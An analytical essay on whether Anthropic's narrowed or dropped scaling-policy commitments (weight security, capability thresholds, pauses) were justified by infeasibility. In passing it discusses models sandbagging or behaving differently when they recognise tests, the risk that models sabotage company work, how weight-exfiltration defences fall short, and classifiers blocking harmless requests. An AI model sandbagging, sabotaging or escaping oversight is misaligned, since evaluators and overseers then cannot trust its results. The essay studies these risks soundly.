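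Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the connection carries at most one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy all of it, and the company has that long to notice. But the limit has to leave room for responses to customers, so a thief can hide more data in a popular product's traffic than in a small research system's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version of this control, which Anthropic introduced with its ASL-3 safeguards.

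### What "currently not possible" meant

RAND's phrase is best read as meaning that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that a company would probably need state help to achieve it. Nevo and colleagues wrote "currently" and recommended research that would make SL5 achievable, so they clearly did not mean that it was impossible for anyone at any time. They also expected that it would "likely require assistance from the national security community".

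Companies cannot easily buy classified threat assessments or specialised government expertise, and without them a company has to guess at what the strongest attackers can do. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that AI companies would benefit from both (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

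RAND's conclusion also depends on how a company uses its models. SecurityWeek quotes the study as saying that protecting models "interacting with the internet" against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". A company that kept a model offline, for a small staff in a guarded building, would find it much easier to protect than one selling access to millions of customers. SL5 is therefore so hard partly because companies want to sell access to their models while securing them. This gives them a powerful commercial reason not to attempt SL5.

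RAND's statement about SL5 supports the infeasibility defence only if Anthropic had promised SL5. Anthropic's old policy never specified what ASL-4 security involved. If ASL-4 security meant SL4, RAND's statement does not apply. Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, both for models that reach the automated research threshold and for models that could help well-resourced teams create novel chemical or biological weapons.

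SL4 may be too low, though. RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of state agencies, and a model that can automate AI research is an obvious candidate for a state's top-priority targets. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety would involve, argued that AI able to speed up AI research more than fivefold needs at least SL5. If the commenter is right, Anthropic can still say that adequate security is currently beyond it, but its recommendation to the industry is too low. It is hard to argue both that SL4 is enough and that RAND has shown the necessary security to be impossible.

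Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those inside the regime would not need to treat each other as threats. A treaty that bound the most capable states could therefore also close the gap, by making a lower level of security sufficient, but no company can arrange such a treaty by itself either.

### The price of stronger security

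Estimates of how long SL5 would take are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it could take five years of research and development and massive investment, probably with government involvement, but presents the problem as tractable. Five years from RAND's study would be 2029. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, so on this estimate SL5 would arrive two to three years late.

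Some groups are trying to make SL5 possible sooner. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force that is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies can adopt. It also describes an Intelligence Security Lab that is working on highly secure computing clusters. These efforts make sense only if SL5 is achievable, and neither group has yet demonstrated it at the scale of a leading developer. The companies' own security teams want better protection that doesn't slow down development.

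Developers may not be able to protect their weights from the strongest state attackers and still work quickly. Mehta reports that, according to Rosen, companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. On an isolated network, a researcher who needs a software library or a dataset cannot simply download it, because somebody has to inspect whatever goes in or out. Equipment takes longer to arrive when the company has to check where every component came from. If only a few people may access the weights, everyone else has to run experiments through restricted tools.

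How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Losing a tenth of researchers' productivity would be a nuisance, while losing half could make a company lose its lead. Anthropic has built test environments to measure the loss but gave no figure when it reported on them in October 2026. It also matters whether all the leading developers accept the same restrictions, because a company that accepts them alone loses time to the others. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks that only a pause would make this level of security possible.

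### How Anthropic's promise narrowed

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic wanted ASL-3 to make theft of model weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive even for states. By March 2025, protection against states that specifically targeted the company had moved up to ASL-4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, 2025).

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3 by excluding all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the attackers it covers. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had access to the systems that process the weights, or could request it. The exclusion therefore applied to the employees best placed to steal the weights.

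Anthropic explained the change in its changelog by saying that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not require protection against such people. At the weapons threshold, the main danger was that large numbers of users would get hold of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, was more likely to cause this than theft, and relatively few employees were capable of theft. At the lower of the two research thresholds, the main danger was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

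One objection to the first part of this explanation is that a single theft can also put an unguarded model in the hands of many users, if the thief publishes the weights or sells copies. Anthropic could answer that this is still less likely than a jailbreak, but a less likely route to catastrophe may be worth guarding against too. The timing also looked bad, because eight days after the amendment Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections. This is what one would expect if Anthropic had adjusted the standard to fit what it could deliver, though it doesn't prove that it did.

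Anthropic's stated reason for the amendment was that protection against insiders was unnecessary, not that it was infeasible. It cited infeasibility only with the February 2026 rewrite, which turned protection against state thieves into a recommendation for the industry. Some critics had warned early on that Anthropic would never reach the original goal. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

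### The dispute over ASL-3

Critics have also argued that Anthropic was not meeting even the narrower standard. ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by large cloud companies, whose employees have physical access to the machines. A cloud company that wanted the weights could form an espionage team from staff who already have that access. On this argument, Anthropic's security can be no better than that of the companies that host its weights.

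An Anthropic employee replied that the standard does cover people at partner companies who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them and broadly in line with the letter and spirit of ASL-3. This was a personal impression, as the employee did not make the decision and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

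Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a company that published enough detail about its defences to prove its case would also help thieves. The public therefore has to rely on the company's word or on reviewers with confidential access. The critics did identify a real difficulty in the promise, because a developer that rents its computers cannot secure them without their owner's cooperation. That dependence may shrink as Anthropic builds its own data centres, and for that reason Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals on 19 October 2026.

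### Anthropic's security research

Since February 2026, Anthropic's plan for reaching state-level security has been to research how to achieve it. It sets targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and archives superseded ones in *Previous goals*. The first target was only to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects by 1 April. Each project was meant to resolve its main open questions within six months. The candidates included continuous vetting of employees in high-risk roles and a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface without handling the raw weights.

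Anthropic had begun two projects by 2 April. In one, staff would simulate the company's main work at a very small scale under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks and physical controls, to learn how much these would reduce productivity. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that anyone checking could trace them to a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an intruder had altered or replaced a model. It would not stop an intruder from copying the weights, so only the first project dealt directly with the promise Anthropic had given up.

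Anthropic had planned to finish an inventory of the components that project needed, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that it could use the same resources for more immediate security improvements. It also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were "a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

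This is Anthropic's most specific claim of infeasibility about security, and it concerns timing. The decision to postpone may well have been sensible, since fixing known weaknesses can reduce risk sooner than planning for extreme ones. But postponing a project to do other work first doesn't show that it was impossible. A company claiming that it could not set up isolated networks in time would have to show that it couldn't have done so even if it had given them priority.

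By October the outlook had improved. Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security, compiled the inventory and begun to put the controls into production. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without any connection to outside networks. It had done little to bring physical security to the same level because it had prioritised other work. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The output-signing project had also produced a working prototype, and during that project Anthropic had started signing all its internal model traffic. The signing had so far revealed one harmless glitch.

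Running a finished model in isolation is easier than isolating training and research, which need more data, software and people. Anthropic has not announced a date for isolating either. Still, within half a year it went from doubting that isolated networks were feasible in the near term to planning its first ones, which suggests that in May it underestimated what it could do.

Anthropic hopes to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements in its broad security-hardening programme by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, it said its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, almost eight months before the hardening was due. Anthropic has not publicly tied the hardening goal to SL4, so meeting the goal would not necessarily mean reaching that level.

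### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected to the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

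The objection is partly valid, because an outside reviewer may not know about defences that a company keeps secret. But outsiders can also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access could have made the ratings too high as easily as too low. Rosen gave the newspaper a similar assessment on the record, saying the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what it takes to stop a state as capable as China.

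According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also treated sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough against these attackers and said that no frontier developer's was. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission deserves more weight than the anonymous accounts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing a good deal that it had no obligation to disclose, some of it alarming.

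A rating just below SL3 would not by itself show that Anthropic was breaching ASL-3, because RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, while Anthropic excluded the most dangerous insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025. A reader who confused the two similarly named standards would think Anthropic had promised more than it had.

Earlier estimates were similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most companies between SL2 and SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If these estimates and the December ratings are roughly right, the leading companies have moved slowly up RAND's scale while their models improved quickly.

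Staying at the same level on RAND's scale may also take more work than it used to, because RAND measured attacks in people, time and money, and AI changes how much a small group can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Stealing a company's weights should be harder than breaking into the company, because the weights should sit behind further barriers. But RAND's third category assumes ten experienced professionals. If AI lets three people do what previously took ten, defences that met SL3 against the attackers of 2024 may no longer meet it.

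Model weights have also become more valuable to steal. Faisal notes that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to reproduce them. That makes a top-priority operation more likely and strengthens the case for aiming for SL5.

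None of this shows that the companies could not have done better. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and served as a US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that they "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. If she is right, the companies are like the man who went to the cinema, because they cannot provide the safeguard when it is due, partly as a result of their own earlier choices. Rosen's call for government help gives them a better excuse, but mainly for SL5. A company that has not yet secured itself against criminals and its own insiders cannot blame all of the shortfall on a lack of state help.

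### Which levels are infeasible, and in what sense?

The table applies the five meanings of "infeasible" to a leading developer that runs a public product, as of December 2026. "Yes" means the level is infeasible in that sense.

| Level | In principle | By the date needed | Without others' cooperation | Except at ruinous cost | Without ceasing to compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | No | No | No | No | No |
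| SL2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| SL3 | No | No, but OpenAI and Anthropic may still fall slightly short | Partly: cloud companies must help where they host the weights | No: Anthropic expected ASL-3, a similar standard, to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff | No |
| SL4 | No | Yes for Anthropic, which has already met the threshold where it recommends roughly this level | Unproven: government help would be useful, but RAND's statement that it is probably necessary concerns SL5 | Unknown: neither company has published a cost | Uncertain: research would slow down, by an amount that nobody has published |
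| SL5 | No: it requires probable success, and RAND recommended research towards it | Yes: "currently not possible" in 2024, and perhaps five years of work | Probably yes | Possibly: one estimate is "massive investment" | Probably yes, if the developer has to take its best models off the internet while rivals do not |

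## What follows when evaluations cannot rule a dangerous capability out?

Premise 2 of the infeasibility defence also includes the claim that the developer cannot show that its models are still below a capability threshold. For some thresholds this is now true, or nearly true. But this inability helps the defence much less than missing security does, because Anthropic had decided in its older policy what it would do when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

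### What thirty failures prove

One verified success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 30 times and it fails every time. If p is its true chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

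(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 10%. Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. When every attempt fails, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts, if the true rate equals the bound |
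|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters because attackers can try again. A model that fails 99 times in 100 may still be useful to someone who can recognise the one good answer. Three hundred attempts at a five-minute task are easy to run, but nobody can run 300 research projects that each take weeks and need experts to grade them.

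The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do. If all 30 used the same poor instructions, they are closer to one independent attempt than to 30, and running 3,000 more would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model succeeds with those instructions.

### Why testers miss capabilities

Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and testers often do it badly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but these techniques can greatly improve a model's results. For example, a model that succeeds on 5% of single tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

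Tests also become too easy. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to treat both AI research thresholds as ruled out while a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was reasonable, since a model that can't do such tasks can't replace a researcher, but once models pass, the test can no longer rule out either threshold.

They have now gone well beyond that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimates of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

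In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend. These reasons are sensible, but they are much weaker evidence than if the model had failed the tasks.

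A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Running the test more times doesn't help if the model is failing deliberately. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It lists as limitations of this argument that the models may be better at it, and may recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

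### The act-as-if rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in common methods for improving a finished model. If they couldn't, Anthropic would upgrade its safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold, and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that ASL-3 was enough.

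The usual argument for requiring safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out is that unnecessary safeguards waste money, while missing ones could lead to many deaths. Under Anthropic's promise, failing to rule out a capability triggered safeguards and was not a reason to revise the promise.

This weakens premise 2 considerably. Anthropic had promised either to prove that every model was below the threshold or to upgrade the safeguards, and a company that can't do the proof may still be able to do the upgrade. Inconclusive tests therefore help excuse dropping the promise only if the company can't upgrade the safeguards either.

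In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. It described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is too capable for a strong argument that the risk is low, but the evidence is too weak for a strong argument that it is high. Version 2.2 of its policy already set out what to do in such a case, so Anthropic had planned for uncertain results. It was less prepared for their political effect. It had hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

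Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR design the original idea and led the 2026 rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the idea overestimated how much the world would learn from evaluations. There was no single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince everyone else. This is a good objection to using thresholds to persuade others, and it may also bear on whether a pause would work as a warning. But it doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to follow its own rule. Anthropic says it did follow the rule, adding the relevant safeguards when it was unsure.

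A better complaint is that the rule could require safeguards for years against a danger that never appears. Since tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, a strict enough version would require safeguards for every model. Version 2.2 was less strict. Staff had to show only that a capability was unlikely, which was easy when weaker models failed enough tests. The rule became burdensome once models could pass the easy tests and the next level of safeguards was ASL-4.

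### Claude Opus 4 and the biology trial

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections against helping people make weapons. It had ruled out the need for anything stronger. It applied the ASL-3 protections anyway and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model did not need them. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that the next models might.

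This upgrade was less voluntary than Anthropic made it sound. The company called the decision proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, but in the same announcement it acknowledged that the higher standard was mandatory for a model it had not yet found to be far enough below the threshold. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic acted because it felt unable to make a good enough case that the risk was low, and version 2.2 required an upgrade in that situation.

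The upgrade was also practical. Its main component was a set of classifiers that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. They needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic kept its promise even though it couldn't rule out the danger.

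Anthropic then looked for better evidence about whether the danger was real. Its models already passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, but answering questions about biology is different from making an experiment work. It therefore supported a long "wet-lab" trial, in which people do physical experiments. Karnofsky describes this as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. More than nine months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

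A trial that appeared in February 2026 fits this description and may be the same one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

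The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture (69% against 55%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but not conclusive. Only a handful of people in either group finished the sequence, and the interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A trial that takes most of a year gives evidence about an older model than the one the company has to decide about, and Anthropic gives this delay as a main reason its own evidence stayed ambiguous.

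By September 2026 the uncertainty had shifted to a higher level of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 accepted that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Two months later it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, after exercises in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated the submitted work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important.

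The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agrees that the model was below the threshold, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have put it above. If each model is only a little better than the last, and the company has not set a cutoff in advance, it can keep concluding that the latest improvement was too small to matter.

### The sixfold buffer

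In its first policy, Anthropic promised that its tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A fourfold increase triggered a new full assessment, so a model that passed one assessment should not have been able to reach the threshold before the next.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions of that kind with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly and adjusted the new policy accordingly, though it thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

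Inability explains the dropped promise much better here. Anthropic did not yet know how to measure what it had said it would measure, and it disclosed this. But a company that cannot measure its safety margin can still allow a larger one by testing more often or upgrading earlier. Anthropic instead extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its most recent round of tests had finished three days late, and the company argued that rushed testers do worse elicitation. That is a fair reason for a longer interval, but the change left Anthropic with less frequent tests and no reliable buffer. Its August 2026 report still listed sudden changes in capability among the limits of its risk assessment.

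### The AI research threshold

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the lower AI research threshold, but it did not want to rely only on this subjective judgement. On 10 February 2026 it therefore also published a sabotage risk report, on the danger that the model might work against the company's interests. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

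In practice, Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 almost as if it had crossed the threshold. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The sabotage report addressed similar risks. The main difference was that Anthropic could decide for itself what a voluntary report had to establish.

Anthropic had no such easy option for AI R&D-5, the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Treating a model as if it had crossed that threshold would have required security against state attackers, which Anthropic did not have. It replaced the policy two weeks after the sabotage report. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross thresholds of this kind within two years. Less than nine months later, the company declared that the threshold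 that succeeded AI R&D-5 had been met.

### The November 2026 determination

Anthropic made that declaration in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, it stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

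Zinner, who quotes both documents, points out that they can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's rate of progress. There are two ways to meet the threshold. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to the first, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The company relied on the second, a doubled rate of progress, which it expected from future models.

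Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the company built the model. If Anthropic waited for them, it would learn of an acceleration months late. In this respect the current threshold is more cautious than the act-as-if rule, which applied to a model that might already be dangerous. But meeting the current threshold has lighter consequences. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it.

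Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The evidence about progress so far is also ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

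A threshold at 2 falls in the middle of that interval. Better tests of individual models would narrow the interval only slightly, because the threshold depends on a comparison with how fast Anthropic would have progressed without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that pace any more, since its researchers now use AI all the time.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision not to place Mythos 5.2 above the threshold, so soon after METR had estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 and possibly as high as 3. His objection is strong if it concerns whether Anthropic as a company had reached the threshold, which Anthropic had conceded the day before his post. It is weaker against the system card, because no single model doubles the rate of progress. METR (2026) had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able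 to fully automate AI research. METR also found it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That finding rested partly on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview, so even the outside assessment did not depend on tests alone.

### Who should decide?

When tests leave so much to judgement, the incentives of the people judging matter. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment came under "distortive pressures". If staff had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own, which Karnofsky thinks could have severely damaged it with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but he prefers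 the new policy partly because it is easier to be honest when a conclusion has less severe consequences.

This is credible because it comes from someone who worked on the policy full-time and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing problem. It also weakens Anthropic's past findings that its models were below the thresholds. People under this kind of pressure can bias a finding without lying, by accepting a reassuring result a little sooner than an alarming one, and ambiguous evidence makes this easy to do.

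But the pressure can also be a reason to take the decision away from the company. An independent assessor who loses nothing when a model crosses a threshold can declare it crossed, and the burdensome consequence can stay in place. Karnofsky accepts part of this, since he supports the new policy's outside review of risk reports. But those reviewers only criticise the company's conclusions and don't decide themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

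Events since the rewrite give Karnofsky's view mixed support. In November, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met on the basis of a forecast. It might have been less willing to do so if a pause had followed automatically. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where a company can be sued for misleading investors, so the lighter consequences may not explain its candor.

Its August risk report is harder to reconcile with his view. The rewritten policy had been in force for months by then, yet the published version still leaned towards the more reassuring answer. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true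 factor was above 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company that is about to sell shares and whose reports are read by rivals and regulators has reasons to understate an acceleration even when no pause depends on it.

METR's work also shows what outside assessors can currently do. It reviewed the August report and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close the July models were to the threshold, which an assessor controlled by the company would probably not have done. The terms of its reviews vary, however. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. For the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could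 review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, especially from a safety perspective, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

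An independent assessor would not remove the uncertainty either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers were as unsure as Anthropic's about how to put it together. Even an assessor with the power to decide would therefore need a rule for cases that nobody can settle. Under the act-as-if rule, METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold would probably have been enough to treat them as having crossed it. Anthropic would then have been required to have security against state attackers, which it lacked.

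## If the safeguard is impossible, does the promise require a pause?

Suppose Anthropic could not have built security against state attackers by the time its models needed it, however hard it had tried. Whether this releases the company depends on what it promised. Inability is at least a partial excuse if the company promised to build the safeguard, but if it promised not to proceed without the safeguard, it can still keep its word by pausing.

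The same difference comes up with a car that has bad brakes. A father who tells his daughter "I'll fix the brakes by Saturday" can't do it if the garage has run out of the part. But if he told her "nobody drives this car until I've fixed the brakes", he can still keep his word by leaving the car in the drive, perhaps for longer than anyone wanted.

### Promises to build and promises to hold back

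In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, delaying their deployment, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Under this wording, inability to comply triggers the pause. Anthropic expected this problem, warning that higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs and that it was generally not possible at the time to give positive evidence of a model's safety.

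Anthropic also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, test its procedures for pausing, and keep its existing models available to partners in the meantime. If a model was close to the next safety level and the security measures for that level were missing, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined the level and put the measures in place. It set no limit on how long the pause could last.

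The first policy also contained promises to build safeguards. For example, Anthropic committed to making its security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal an ASL-3 model. But it had to do this before training such a model, so if it failed, it could still comply by not training one.

Versions 2.0 (2024) and 2.1 (2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both describe the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company has adequate safeguards. By then the detailed rules gave the company more room, because it could use interim measures while it finished the proper ones. Still, if it could not show that its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". It also had to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model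 that reached it, so it could not avoid the promise by leaving ASL-4 undefined.

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was sure to pass. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it decided against this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists mostly of promises to do things, such as completing security research projects and publishing risk reports. Inability is a better excuse for breaking these than for breaking promises to hold back, since a company can't complete a research project by pausing. Most of the policy's remaining promises to hold back depend on what competitors do.

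In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the old commitments to pause as "implied". That word is too weak for the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause". But he agrees with the critics that the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone at the upper thresholds.

### From "safeguard or pause" to "pause"

Anthropic could break a promise to hold back only by going ahead without the safeguard. It would keep the promise by having the safeguard, pausing, or both.

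Let S mean that the required safeguard is in place, and P that the developer pauses the training and release of models past the threshold. C means that a model has crossed the threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. O stands for "the developer ought to bring it about that", and ∨ for "or". The argument for a pause is then:

1. C → O(S ∨ P). If the threshold is crossed, the developer ought to have the safeguard or pause.
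2. C. A model has crossed the threshold, or the developer can't rule it out.
3. So O(S ∨ P). The developer ought to have the safeguard or pause.
4. S is impossible.
5. P is possible.
6. So O(P). The developer ought to pause.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 6 relies on a rule from standard deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties. If one thing cannot come about without another, anyone who ought to bring about the first ought to bring about the second. Once S is impossible, "S or P" can't come about without P.

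"Ought implies can" doesn't block the argument, whether or not the principle is true. It would cancel the duty in step 3 only if the developer could do neither of the two things. With ◇ for "it is possible that" and ¬ for "not":

¬◇(S ∨ P) if and only if ¬◇S and ¬◇P.

A developer that wants to use the principle has to show both that it can't pause and that S is impossible.

Someone who borrows a bicycle might promise to return it or pay for it. If a thief takes the bicycle, the borrower can't return it but still has to pay. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a party who may perform in several ways is likewise not released when one of them becomes impracticable, as long as another remains practicable.

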